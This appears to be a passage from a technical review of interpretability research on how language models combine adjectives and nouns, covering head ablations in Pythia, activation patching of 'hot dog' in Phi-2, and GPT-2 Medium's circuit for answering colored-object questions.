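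The method also leaves part of each head working. If the query and key matrices are zero, and no bias terms add to the scores, every score is zero and the softmax gives the same weight to every token the head can read. The head still writes the average of those tokens' values into the residual stream. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses uniform weights like these as an ablation and describes it as removing attention that depends on content. If each word of "He saw a furry bat" is one token, a zeroed head at "bat" gives "furry" a weight of 0.2. That is well below the 0.76 that (3,2) usually gives the modifier, but some of the modifier's information can still reach the noun.

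The experiment therefore measures the benefit of attending selectively to the modifier, and it may underestimate what the whole head contributes. It also does not show what information the head moves, because Rivière and Trott left analysis of the value matrices for future work. Head (3,2) might copy the meaning of "marinated" to "lamb", or only a general signal that the lamb is food. Either could separate the two meanings of "lamb" well enough to affect R².

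### Redundancy

Rivière and Trott explain the difference between the two models mainly by redundancy. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has 24, so the larger model is more likely to have several heads that do the same work. Disabling one of them would then have little effect.

Earlier pruning experiments make this plausible. Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 heads in a translation encoder and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Unlike in the Pythia ablations, the encoder kept training as they removed heads, so the remaining heads could adapt. The last heads removed were those that attended to neighboring words or followed grammatical relations. But a clear attention pattern does not guarantee that a head matters. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of such studies, describes a six-layer translation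 model in which some heads with easily interpreted patterns were dispensable and some with obscure patterns were critical.

Redundant heads may carry the same information all the time, or one may be a backup that contributes little until others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a backup head in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to name the right one of two people. The head attended to the correct name but added only 0.07 to that name's lead in score over the other. After the researchers removed the heads that normally produce this lead, the backup head added 0.21. Ablating the backup head alone would have made it look almost useless.

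*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found backup heads in Pythia-410M too, by removing ten of its retrieval heads (which fetch information from earlier in the text) one after another. As the remaining retrieval heads contributed less, the backup heads contributed more. Rivière and Trott studied different heads, so the result shows only that the model can compensate in this way.

Information about "marinated" could also reach "lamb" by a simpler route that needs no backup. Copying the information to "lamb" doesn't remove it from "marinated", so later heads at "lamb" can read it again. In the last two layers of Pythia-410M, heads (23,8) and (24,8) attend to modifiers. If the early heads fail, these could still bring the information to the noun by the 24th layer. That would be consistent with a small loss in the early layers that disappears by the end, although Rivière and Trott did not test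 it.

Disabling many heads together would test these explanations better. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) did this for induction heads. Removing the five clearest ones eliminated only 4.7% of the benefit of repetition in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. In Pythia-2.8B, the researchers removed 443 of the 1,024 heads, a group they had identified as connected, and eliminated 97.1% of the benefit. Removing 443 of the other heads eliminated 2.9%. An ability can therefore depend almost entirely on one large group of heads even when removing its most obvious members has little effect. It is unknown whether modifiers in Pythia-410M work the same way, since Rivière and Trott's result there concerns individual heads.

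### One modifier at a time

Rivière and Trott also leave open whether the heads respond specifically to ambiguous nouns. They suggest comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork", since "pork" has only one relevant meaning. If the heads attend to "marinated" equally in both phrases, they probably process modifiers in general, and ambiguous nouns were just a convenient way to detect them.

Each sentence in the study has only one relevant modifier, so the results don't show which one a head would attend to if there were two. In "red square and blue circle", a head like (3,2) would probably do well at "circle", because it tends to attend to the word directly before the noun. Head (3,1) is harder to predict. It can attend to "friendly" across "sort of", so it might also attend from "circle" back to "red". To avoid that, it would have to treat "square" differently from "sort", which is also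 a noun, and no sentence in the study tests whether it does.

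## How "hot" changes "dog" in Phi-2

The Pythia experiments measured how strongly a noun attends to its modifier, but not what information the attention heads move or what the model does with it afterwards. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) examines both, using the phrase "hot dog" in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in 2023. Phi-2 is small and old by current standards.

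Phi-2 continues "The hot dog was" with "too spicy for the child" and "The cold dog was" with "shivering in the snow". The prompts differ by only one word, and "dog" has the same starting vector in both. "Dog" alone suggests an animal and "hot" alone suggests heat, so the model has to combine the two words to interpret "hot dog" as food.

### Reading the difference between two runs

A model turns its final state into scores for the next token by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. In 2020, the post *interpreting GPT* applied the same step to GPT-2's earlier layers. This method, the logit lens, turns any state into a ranked list of words. In the middle layers, the top words are often common ones that could continue almost any text. Phi-2's state at "was" gives words such as "not" and "more" for both prompts.

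Tuomi subtracts one run's state from the other's before converting the result into words:

scores = W (h_hot − h_cold)

Here h_hot and h_cold are the states at the same position and layer in the two runs, and W is the unembedding matrix. Whatever the runs have in common cancels out. The highest-scoring words are those promoted more strongly in the hot-dog run than in the cold-dog run, and the lowest-scoring words are the reverse. At "was", the top words from layer 8 onward include "fried", "crispy" and "delicious". The lowest-scoring words include "grooming" and "Paw".

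The two prompts have to be identical apart from the difference being tested. When one began with "The" and the other with "the", the highest-ranked food word in layer 20 dropped from rank 3 to rank 12. The first token's state vector is about 20 times as long as the others, so even a trivial difference there can outweigh the one being tested. Starting both prompts with "My grandmother said that" gave the clearest result.

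The particular top words are limited evidence of what a model distinguishes. Tuomi compared five Pythia-410M models that differed only in their random starting values. The same contrasts produced almost entirely different top words across the models, although every model made the underlying distinctions. A word's absence also doesn't show that the information is missing, because part of a state may not line up with any token.

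### From "hot" to "dog" to "was"

Before layer 0, Phi-2's first layer, the difference between the two runs at "dog" is zero because the token is the same in both. After layer 0, the difference reads as "hot, molten".

Only attention can have brought this information to "dog", because the attention heads and the MLP in each layer of Phi-2 work in parallel from the same input, so the MLP in layer 0 receives only the current token. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points this out for the Pythia models, which have the same design. The difference at "was" also reads "hot, fiery" after layer 0, so this early copying isn't limited to the noun that "hot" describes.

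Food-related words first appear in layer 4. Tuomi compared the outputs of the layer's MLP and attention at "dog" in the two runs. The MLP outputs differed by a vector of length 20.0 and the attention outputs by one of length 3.8, and "fried" was among the top words only for the MLP. The MLP therefore seems to detect the combination of "dog" with the information about "hot" that attention had already brought in.

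Hundreds of neurons contribute to the MLP's output in the food direction, and the ten strongest supply only about 10% of it. Some neurons promote words such as "cooked", while others suppress words such as "puppies".

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes how a group of neurons can identify a compound when no single neuron does so reliably. The researchers searched Pythia models for neurons that respond to "social security" but not to either word in other phrases, and did the same for 20 other compounds. They found many in the early layers, but these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activity of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else.

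The reading of "fried" at "dog" is weak, even though it tops the list at layer 5. Its direction accounts for only 0.6% of the squared length of the difference, and Tuomi calculates that a token in a model of this size must exceed 0.89% to stand out from chance matches. Tuomi got clearer evidence from a probe trained to separate food nouns such as "steak" from animal nouns such as "poodle". At "dog", the probe gave a probability of food of 1.00 in "hot dog" and 0.00 in "cold dog". However, hot things are often food, so the probe might be responding partly to heat. A phrase such as "hot poodle" would have been a useful check.

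Tuomi also compared "hot dog" with "angry dog", "old dog", "pet dog" and "stray dog". The differences at "dog" pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.84 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Tuomi concludes that the differences represent food rather than temperature. However, every comparison includes "hot", so heat would remain in all the differences. Some similarity is also expected, because subtracting unrelated vectors of equal length from the same vector gives differences with a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

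In layer 5, head 19 attends from "was" to "dog", with a weight of 0.91 in the hot-dog run and 0.74 in the cold-dog run. The main difference between the runs is the information the head gets from "dog". In the hot-dog run, its output reads "cooked, eaten".

### Replacing one state at a time

Tuomi then tested this account with activation patching. Each row of the table shows the result of replacing the hot-dog run's state at one position and layer with the corresponding state from the cold-dog run. The probability given is the total probability that the next token is a food word. It is only 0.16 even without a patch, because the most likely next words are neutral ones such as "too" and "more".

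| State replaced | Layer | Probability of food words | Subject of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 | Food that is too spicy |
| "hot" | 2 | 0.13 | Food that is too hot |
| "dog" | 2 | 0.00 | A panting animal |
| "dog" | 8 | 0.02 | Unclear, something children like |
| "dog" | 20 | 0.13 | Food that is too spicy |
| "was" | 2 | 0.16 | Food that costs more than a hamburger |
| "was" | 12 | 0.06 | Food cooking in an oven |
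| "was" | 20 | 0.00 | A shivering animal |

The results for "dog" are the strongest evidence that the model transfers the adjective's information to the noun. Replacing the state at "dog" in layer 2 removes the food reading completely, while replacing the state at "hot" in the same layer has little effect.

The copy from "hot" to "dog" in layer 0 is a well-supported inference. Replacing "hot" before layer 0 would turn the run into the cold-dog run, since nothing else differs. The same replacement at layer 2 leaves most of the food probability intact, so the necessary information must already have left "hot". The readings show that layer 0 had brought some information about heat to "dog". But Tuomi never disabled attention in layer 0, so the experiment does not establish that this layer's copy was enough, and layer 1 may have contributed too.

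Tuomi also infers the role of the layer 4 MLP from the size of its write and the appearance of "fried". Replacing the whole state at "dog" in layer 2 changes the input to the MLP and to every later component that reads from that position. To isolate the MLP, Tuomi would have had to disable it or replace only its output.

The claim that head 19 carries the food meaning has the weakest support. The head runs in layer 5, yet replacing "dog" at layer 8 still cuts the probability from 0.16 to 0.02. If head 19 had already moved all the necessary information to "was", this later patch should have had little effect. Later heads therefore matter a great deal, either because they move most of the food information to "was" after layer 8, or because they bring in animal information from the replaced state and override what head 19 delivered.

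The patches at "was" suggest that the food meaning moves there gradually from "dog". Replacing the state at "was" at layer 12 lowers the probability to 0.06, but the continuation is still about cooking, presumably because later layers can copy the food meaning from "dog" again. By layer 20 the transfer is complete. Replacing the state at "dog" then leaves the probability at 0.13, while replacing the state at "was" reduces it to zero.

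Tuomi calls the patching a qualitative trace rather than a measurement, partly because other components can compensate for a replaced state and hide its importance. "Hot dog" is also one of the most illustrative cases from several hundred readings, so it doesn't show how often a phrase can be traced this clearly.

### Edible and not a pet

A "hot dog" differs from a "cold dog" in three ways: it is edible, it isn't a pet and it is hotter. Tuomi built a direction for each difference. The edible direction is the average state for nouns such as "steak" and "burger" minus the average for objects such as "rock" and "chair". The pet direction is the average for "puppy" and "kitten" minus the same object average. The temperature direction is the average change in state when "hot" replaces "cold" before nouns such as "soup" and "coffee".

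Tuomi then moved the cold-dog state at "was" toward the hot-dog state along one or more of these directions. The table gives the resulting share of food words among food and animal words. Before any move, this share is 0.00 for "cold dog" and 1.00 for "hot dog".

| Layer | More edible | Less of a pet | Hotter | More edible and less of a pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
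| 16 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In layer 20, the edible and pet directions each have little effect alone, but together they produce almost the full effect. Tuomi takes this to mean that the model predicts food only when edibility is high and petness is low.

That is correct for these particular changes, but it does not show that the two directions interact. Suppose that making the dog more edible multiplies the odds of food over animal words by about 4,900, and making it less of a pet multiplies them by about 1,600, whatever the other direction does. If the odds start at 6 in a million, the shares are 0.03 for the first change alone, 0.01 for the second alone and 0.98 for both, as in the table. The published starting share of 0.00 is consistent with odds that low or much higher, so independent effects remain possible.

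Making the cold dog hotter had no effect in any of the four layers. It should have turned the dog into food if the state for "hot dog" were simply "dog" plus what "hot" adds to any noun, so the difference between the two runs contains something beyond the usual contribution of "hot". The division into three parts is approximate because the directions overlap somewhat (Tuomi gives a cosine similarity of 0.37) and depend on the nouns used to build them.

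### The same phrase in Pythia and Qwen

Tuomi repeated the readings, but not the patching, on Pythia-1.4B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. In both, the difference at "was" gives food-related words, such as "burgers" from layer 14 in Pythia and "flavor" from layer 12 in Qwen. In Phi-2, this starts at layer 5.

The readings at "dog" are less clear. In Phi-2, "fried" ranks first, but the best food word ranks 17th in Pythia and 60th in Qwen. Averaging over the five comparisons with other dogs improves these ranks to 3rd and 20th. Probes detect the food meaning in all three models. In Pythia and Qwen, they give "dog" a food probability of 0.99 and 1.00 in "hot dog", against 0.01 and 0.00 in "cold dog".

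Qwen's output also distinguishes the phrases, continuing "The hot dog was" with "a popular food item" and "The cold dog was" with "barking at the moon". Pythia's continuations, "a hit" and "still there, and still there", give little sign that it uses the distinction its probe detects. Without patching, the results for both models show that the information is present at the noun and later at "was", but not that it moves from one to the other, since the models can also attend to "hot" directly from "was".

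### Adding "red" to "ball"

"Hot dog" is a fixed compound that Phi-2 must have seen many times in training, and the model has to learn its meaning as a unit. A red square is a square that is red, so the model might process "red square" without anything like the recognition step in layer 4.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, use a decomposition that makes this difference precise. They apply it to words and grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun or a verb, but it works equally well for adjectives and nouns:

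state(a, n) = μ + α(a) + β(n) + γ(a, n)

Here μ is the average state over all phrases, α(a) and β(n) are the average contributions of adjective a and noun n, and γ(a, n) is whatever remains for that particular pair. If γ is zero for every pair, composition is additive, and changing "red" to "blue" has the same effect on "square" as on "circle". "Hot dog" has a meaning that neither word contributes in other phrases, so it needs a substantial γ.

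Attention and MLPs can supply different parts of this sum. An attention head that copies "hot" onto "dog" only adds one transformed vector to another. An MLP responds nonlinearly to the result, so it can add something for "hot dog" that it doesn't add for "hot soup" or "cold dog".

Some γ probably exists even for ordinary phrases. Houghton and colleagues found an interaction between word and grammatical class that grew from layer to layer in all six language models they tested. They also trained small networks on artificial languages in which the parts combined by addition alone. Networks with a standard nonlinearity still developed a slight interaction, detectable in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. A small γ for "red square" would therefore not mean the model treats the phrase as a compound.

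Addition does seem to come close for colors. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) tested embedding models, which convert a whole text into a single vector. The study combined 12 colors with 25 nouns and compared each phrase's vector with the sum of its two words' vectors. In models from Google and Mistral, "red" plus "ball" was almost as close to "red ball" as "red-colored ball" was, and closer than "ball is red-colored". In OpenAI's model, the sum was not clearly closer than "ball is red-colored".

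Closeness to the sum is a weak test, though. Nagar and colleagues also tried compounds written as one word, including "hotdog", "hamstring" and "dumbbell". With Mistral's model, the average cosine similarity between the compound and the sum of its parts was 0.854. For invented compounds such as "zoodough", which have no established meaning, it was 0.862. If the measure detected meanings that neither part has alone, the real compounds should have scored noticeably lower. The vectors also represent whole phrases, so the result does not show what a language model stores at the word "ball".

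Even outside fixed compounds, some adjectives do not simply add a property. A fake gun is not both fake and a gun, and *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) discusses "fake" as a standard problem for theories that intersect the meanings of the adjective and the noun. What "fake" takes away also depends on the noun, since a fake gun cannot shoot, while fake fur did not come from an animal. Adding the same vector to both nouns is unlikely to capture this difference. Colors can also be part of a special meaning. Nagar and colleagues mention "Red Cross", which usually refers to an organization.

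Some phrases fall between "red ball" and "hot dog" because the adjective selects one of the noun's existing meanings. Tuomi compared "The steep bank was" with "The closed bank was" in Phi-2 and read the difference at "bank". In the later layers, the steep bank gives "slopes" and "erosion", and the closed bank gives "doors" and "branch". Some of these words could come from the adjective alone, such as "slopes", which is close in meaning to "steep". "Erosion" and "branch" are better evidence that the model has selected the riverbank or the financial meaning.

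This resembles "marinated lamb" more than "hot dog", because "bank" already has both meanings and the adjective only has to shift it toward one. The result shows that an ordinary adjective can change what a noun's state represents in Phi-2, but Tuomi did no patching here, so we don't know whether the model's later predictions depend on that state. "Red" does not need to disambiguate "square" in the same way. The model could add the color to the noun's state, or leave the color at "red" and retrieve it later.

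### Joining the pieces of a word

Models face a similar problem when a tokenizer splits a word. A model that receives "po" and "or" has to combine them to get the meaning of "poor", which neither piece has alone. Researchers call this detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) mentions an early example, neurons that respond to "Libertarian" after the tokenizer splits it into "Libert" and "arian".

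Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to separate the roles of attention and the MLP. They split words that Llama2-7B normally reads as one token into two pieces, then compared the state at the second piece in a late layer with the state for the intact word. The model reconstructs some words much better than others. The similarity is 0.91 when the pieces are "po" and "or", but only 0.48 when they are "err" and "or".

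The second piece is the same in "poor" and "error", so only attention can supply the information at "or" that distinguishes the two words. Busigin and Pinter copied the layer 1 attention output at "or" from the run on the successful word into the run on the other word. Across thousands of such pairs, this moved the result 53% of the way toward the successful word. They then used pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food". Replacing the attention output now had almost no effect (1%), while replacing the MLP output in the same layer moved the result 53% of the way.

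This supports the view that attention brings information about the first piece and the MLP combines it with the second. The output of the main attention heads points only very weakly toward the finished word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, so attention alone does not supply the word's meaning. In Tuomi's account of "hot dog", information about heat likewise reaches "dog" first, and information about food appears only after an MLP has acted. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models, including three Pythia models but not Phi-2.

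*From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes the kind of MLP test that is missing for "hot dog". The researchers split off endings such as "ing" and identified the MLP layers whose output could be read as the original word. Disabling those layers sharply reduced how often the model recovered the word, while disabling the same number of random MLP layers made little difference. If the layer 4 MLP in Phi-2 recognizes "hot dog", disabling it at "dog" should similarly weaken the food reading.

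Idioms are a closer parallel because they consist of whole words. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) studied phrases such as "a piece of cake" in Google's Gemma 2-2B. Gomes replaced individual inputs to attention heads with those from nearly identical phrases such as "a slice of cake", then measured how similar the model's state remained to its state for "That was easy". Attention between the idiom's words mattered mainly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning appeared in layers 3 to 5, mostly at the last word.

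The experiment tested the attention step directly, which Tuomi did not do for "hot dog". However, Gomes did not alter the processing within each position, so the role of the MLPs is inferred from the timing. Several idioms used the same attention heads, but each idiom had its own match between queries and keys. In one head, "bucket" matched "kicked" much more strongly than it matched "missed" or "faced". A model can learn such a match for a common idiom, but it needs a more general mechanism to handle any color with any shape.

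Busigin and Pinter also tested whether ordinary phrases depend on early attention in the same way. They repeated the layer 1 attention patch on pairs of two-word sequences with the same second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure suited to both cases, the patch moved the result 50.8% of the way for split words but only 6.2% for ordinary sequences. Attention therefore carries information between neighboring words too, but patching it at layer 1 has only about an eighth of the effect. The published example changes only the article, which adds little to the meaning of "cat", so the effect for a color could be larger. Researchers could test this by applying the same patch to "red square" and "blue square" and comparing the effect with that of patching "hot dog" and "cold dog".

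## How models answer "What color is the pencil?"

In Phi-2, information about "hot" moves to "dog", and the model's predictions depend on the combined state there. When GPT-2 Medium answers questions about an object's color, attention heads at the end of the prompt instead attend to the color words themselves and copy one of them into the answer.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) identifies which heads do this in GPT-2 Medium. The model dates from 2019 and is far weaker than current models, but that is useful here because it gets about half of the questions wrong, so researchers can study its errors as well as its successes.

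Each prompt lists three colored objects, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and ends with the question "What color is the pencil?" A similar list, with its own question and answer, comes first so that the model continues with a color. Merullo and colleagues built 1,000 prompts from 17 household objects and eight colors, simplifying a task from BIG-Bench, a collection of tests for language models. No object or color appears twice in the same list.

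GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colors in the second list, but its answer was correct only 49.6% of the time. Guessing at random among the three would be correct 33.3% of the time. A model that always answered 24% of the questions correctly and guessed at random on the rest would score about as well as GPT-2 Medium.

The errors are misbindings. The model answers with a color from the right list, but it names the color of the necklace or the lighter instead of the pencil's.

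### From "pencil" to "blue"

Merullo and colleagues used path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. It lets a change in one head's output reach only a chosen destination, such as the final scores or the queries of certain later heads, and keeps the other attention heads at their original outputs. This let them work backward from the answer, first finding the heads that affect the scores directly, then the heads that affect those heads.

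The earliest heads in the circuit work at the second "pencil", the one in the question. Duplicate token heads such as 6.4 (head 4 in layer 6, counting both from 0) attend from there to the first "pencil". Induction heads such as 9.3 attend to the comma just after the first "pencil". These heads bring information from the pencil's place in the list to the question.

Heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 then collect information about the question at the last token of the prompt, a colon. Merullo and colleagues call them content gatherer heads. They attend mostly to the second "pencil" and the word "color".

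Mover heads produce the answer by attending from the colon to the color words in the list and raising the score of whichever color they attend to. The two strongest, heads 15.14 and 16.15, account for 28% and 13% of the difference in score between the right color and a wrong one.

The final copy therefore seems to come from the adjective's position. Attention weights alone would not establish this, but Merullo and colleagues also compared each mover head's output with the vocabulary and found that the more a head attends to a color word, the more its output promotes that word. Path patching confirmed that these outputs affect the answer. The study did not run the most direct test, which would be to replace the state at "blue" in a late layer and leave everything else unchanged.

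To test the content gatherers, the researchers stopped them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Chance alone would move a score on 1,000 prompts by a point or two. Doing the same to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers made no difference. The table includes these results and those of a later experiment that forced other heads to attend to the wrong colors.

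| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6 |
| Random heads blocked from the question (average) | 49.9 |
| Content gatherers blocked from the question | 35 |
| Head 19.1 forced to attend to the wrong colors | 78.1 |
| Heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 forced to attend to the wrong colors | 81.5 |
| All four heads forced to attend to the wrong colors | 93.7 |

Blocking only the second "pencil" lowered accuracy to about the same level, while blocking only "color" did not lower it. The object's name is therefore the essential part of what these heads collect. The model may still use the word "color", because the earlier question and answer also show that a color should come next and could compensate when the word is blocked.

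The analysis traced paths between attention heads but not MLPs, which Merullo and colleagues say play almost no part in this task. To name the pencil's color, the model only has to find a word and repeat it. With "hot dog", by contrast, an MLP seems to produce a meaning that neither word has alone.

### The same heads in other tasks and models

Merullo and colleagues chose the color task because they expected it to resemble one in which a model reads about Matthew and Robert and must complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". Earlier work had traced how GPT-2 Small does that task. In GPT-2 Medium, 32 heads were among the most important for at least one of the two tasks, and 25 of them were important for both. The mover heads therefore copy items from earlier in the text, not just colors or other adjectives, and other heads influence which item they copy.

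Preliminary tests suggest that GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL also use mover heads for both tasks, but not always the same ones. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. The researchers traced only the last step in these models, so it is unknown whether the models collect information about the question in the same way.

Names such as "duplicate token head" describe what a head does on particular prompts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that describes what each head in a circuit does. They compared its descriptions with those published by researchers for six circuits, including the one for colored objects. Some disagreements came from weaknesses in the published descriptions. In a different circuit, in Pythia-160M, researchers had labeled one head a "previous-token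 head", but it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts.

For the color task, Merullo and colleagues also tested the earliest heads on random repeated sequences and found that the important ones responded strongly to repetition. The label "duplicate token head" is therefore fairly safe, but the test does not show what information these heads carry from one "pencil" to the other.

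### Choosing the wrong color

Since the model always picks a color from the right list, the mover heads evidently don't reliably select the correct one of the three. In the task with names, other heads help with this selection. Duplicate token heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice, and inhibition heads use this to reduce the mover heads' attention to "Robert", so the mover heads copy "Matthew" instead. GPT-2 Medium ranked the right name above the wrong one in every prompt.

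The same inhibition heads are active in the color task, but they do not help. They spread weak attention over all three colors and the answer to the earlier question, without favoring the wrong colors. Replacing their outputs with those from another prompt increased the right color's lead by around 1 to 3%. Repetition cannot guide them in the same way, because the repeated word is "pencil", which the model has to match to its color rather than avoid.

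Merullo and colleagues then forced the three inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colors. When the question was about the blue pencil, they split each head's attention at the colon equally between "black" and "yellow". They did the same to head 19.1, a negative mover head, which lowers the score of any word it attends to. In ordinary runs of the color task, 19.1 attends mostly to the first token and has little effect.

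With all four heads changed, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The change introduced no new errors, so it corrected about 440 of the 504 wrong answers. But the researchers had to specify which two colors were wrong, which left only one of the three as a possible answer. To suppress "black" and "yellow" by itself, the model would first have to determine that neither belongs to the pencil, which requires solving the binding problem. The experiment shows how later heads respond to a correct signal, but not how the model could produce that signal.

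Changing head 19.1 alone lowers the scores of the wrong colors directly, so accuracy could rise without any other head responding. Changing only the inhibition heads is a better test, because most of their effect has to pass through the mover heads. Merullo and colleagues found the response they had predicted from the task with names. On prompts that the model already answered correctly, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average and their attention to the right color rose by 2.7%. The mover heads' contribution to the right color's score roughly tripled.

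Merullo and colleagues attribute a large share of the model's errors to head 19.15, which attends too readily to "brown", and to a lesser extent "orange", and promotes either color whether or not it is the answer. So this head may cause the model to answer "brown" even when the model has adequate information about which color goes with the pencil.

Merullo and colleagues speculate that GPT-2 Medium fails to suppress the wrong colors by itself because information about the question arrives too late. The order of the layers makes this plausible. Inhibition head 12.3 cannot use the output of content gatherer 12.15, which is in the same layer. It can use the outputs of 11.6 and 11.7, but these may be incomplete. A larger model might have suitable heads in later layers. Merullo and colleagues did not test the timing explanation, for instance by supplying the finished information to an earlier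 layer.

### What directs the mover heads to "blue"

The circuit leaves out the step that connects "blue" to "pencil" when the question asks about the pencil. Because of the causal mask, the key that a mover head computes at "blue" can mark the word as a color, and perhaps as the first color in the list, but not as the pencil's color, so something else has to connect the two words.

Path patching could not have revealed this connection with the prompts that Merullo and colleagues used. The two prompts in each pair had the same list and differed only in which object the question named, so all the states before the object word in the question, including those at "blue" and the first "pencil", are identical in both runs. If an early head copied "blue" onto "pencil", its output there would be the same in both runs, and swapping one for the other would change nothing. With these prompts, the method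 can find only heads whose output depends on which object the question names.

At least three accounts fit the published results. All of them are conjecture.

The link could be the position of the first "pencil". A duplicate token head would carry that position to the second "pencil", a content gatherer would pass it on to the colon, and the mover heads would favor a color word just before that position. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position in the text, so its heads have access to this information.

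The model could also match the words by order. The state at the first "pencil" might represent it as the first object, and the key at "blue" might mark it as the first color. The mover heads would then need only a signal for "first". Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs are a related possibility, since the model could attach the same tag to both words without storing either word in the other's state.

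In the third account, heads carry the color itself. The first "pencil" can attend to "blue", so its state may already contain the color. Heads could carry the color to the second "pencil" and then to the colon, where its presence in the query would make the mover heads attend to "blue". The model would then be using transfer and retrieval together, and the final copy from "blue" would strengthen information that had already passed through the noun.

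Researchers could distinguish between these accounts by running the model on a list with a green pencil, saving the state at the first "pencil" from a middle layer, and inserting it into the run with the blue pencil. If the mover heads stopped favoring "blue", they would depend on the color stored at the noun. If they continued to favor it, the link would more likely be the object's position in the text or its order in the list. Every prompt in the study has the same number of tokens, so these two vary together. Researchers could separate them by varying the length of the descriptions.

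Merullo and colleagues' study includes some evidence about order in its appendices. The researchers prevented the content gatherers from attending to the second "pencil". When the right color was first or third in the list, the five main mover heads then attended less to it and more to the wrong colors. This did not happen when the right color was second. The effect of information about the object on the choice therefore depends on the color's place in the list. This is compatible with a link based on order, but a model could also tend to favor one place in a list however it connects colors with objects.

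### A signal for an item's place in a list

A follow-up gives more direct evidence that mover heads can respond to order. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) returned to the task with names, this time in GPT-2 Small. They split each inhibition head's output matrix into simple components, each of which can write along only one line in the residual stream. They then replaced the output a head had computed from the text with a chosen point on one of these lines.

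Moving the point one way made a mover head avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made the head avoid the second. This worked whichever name came first. The inserted vector contained nothing from the text itself, so it could only indicate a place in the order, not "Mary" or "John".

Changing a model's attention does not necessarily change its answer, so the researchers also swapped these components between closely matched prompts. The swap removed 97.5% of the correct name's lead in score, but changed the answer to the other name in only 35% of cases. The signal strongly influences the choice, but other factors evidently do too.

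In a second task with longer lists, the prompt named several objects, then repeated all but one of them in a different order, and GPT-2 Small had to supply the missing one. With one component, the researchers could direct the mover head to little more than the first or last object. With three, they could also direct it to objects in between, because different regions of the three-dimensional space corresponded to different places in the list. At around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up.

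When the researchers set the components to suit the right answer, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. As in the color task, the intervention required knowing the answer in advance. The gains show that the later heads can use a better signal than the model normally produces.

This kind of order signal would solve the problem of "blue" and "pencil", because a mover head that received "first" could attend to the first color even though the state there contained nothing about the object. But *Talking Heads* does not show that GPT-2 Medium does this. In the smaller model, the order signal comes from inhibition heads, and those heads contribute nothing useful in the color task. Content gatherers direct the mover heads in that task, and nobody has shown that they send the same kind of signal.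 The model also did not need to track any adjectives for the objects in the longer lists.

Newer models seem to combine position with other cues, as *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

### Two adjectives for each object

A later study, *Language models can associate objects with their features without forming integrated representations* (Han and McClelland, 2025), gave each object two properties instead of just a color. It used sentences describing two objects, such as "the table is small and orange" followed by "the phone is green and big", and had a model supply the phone's color. The study compared two ways the model might answer. The model could build an integrated representation, in which the state at one position holds all of an object's features, or it could leave the features at separate positions and retrieve only the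 one needed to answer.

Han and McClelland used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the answer passes through a particular part of the model. In the one model they examined, a small set of attention heads in the upper layers located and copied the requested feature. These heads were necessary and sufficient for the task. They conclude that language models do not rely on integrated object representations to complete it.

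The study is a poster at CogInterp, a NeurIPS workshop (*Accepted Papers*), which limited papers to four pages (*Call for Papers*, 2025), so it is a short report and not yet an extensive test across models. But its finding fits the mover heads in GPT-2 Medium, since in both cases late heads copy the single property needed to answer the question.

If the copying heads are enough to produce the answer, the model does not need a merged representation for this task. It may still build one that has no effect on this answer, and it may use that representation for something else.

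The fact that the heads are necessary is also weak evidence against merging. Even if the model combined "phone", "green" and "big" at one position, a head at the end of the sentence would still have to bring the color from there to the position where the model predicts the next word. Disabling that head would remove the answer whether the head read from a merged state or a separate one. The useful evidence is where the heads read from and what the states there contain.

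### What the word order allows

In Han and McClelland's task, each noun comes before its adjectives. Because of the causal mask, the model cannot use "small" or "orange" when it computes the representation at "table". The lack of a merged representation at the noun would therefore result from the word order, and would not show what the model does when the adjectives come first.

Merging remains possible at later words. The table shows which parts of each object's own description could be present at each position.

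| Position | Information that could be present about the object |
|---|---|
| "table" | table |
| "small" | table, small |
| "orange" | table, small, orange |
| "phone" | phone |
| "green" | phone, green |
| "big" | phone, green, big |

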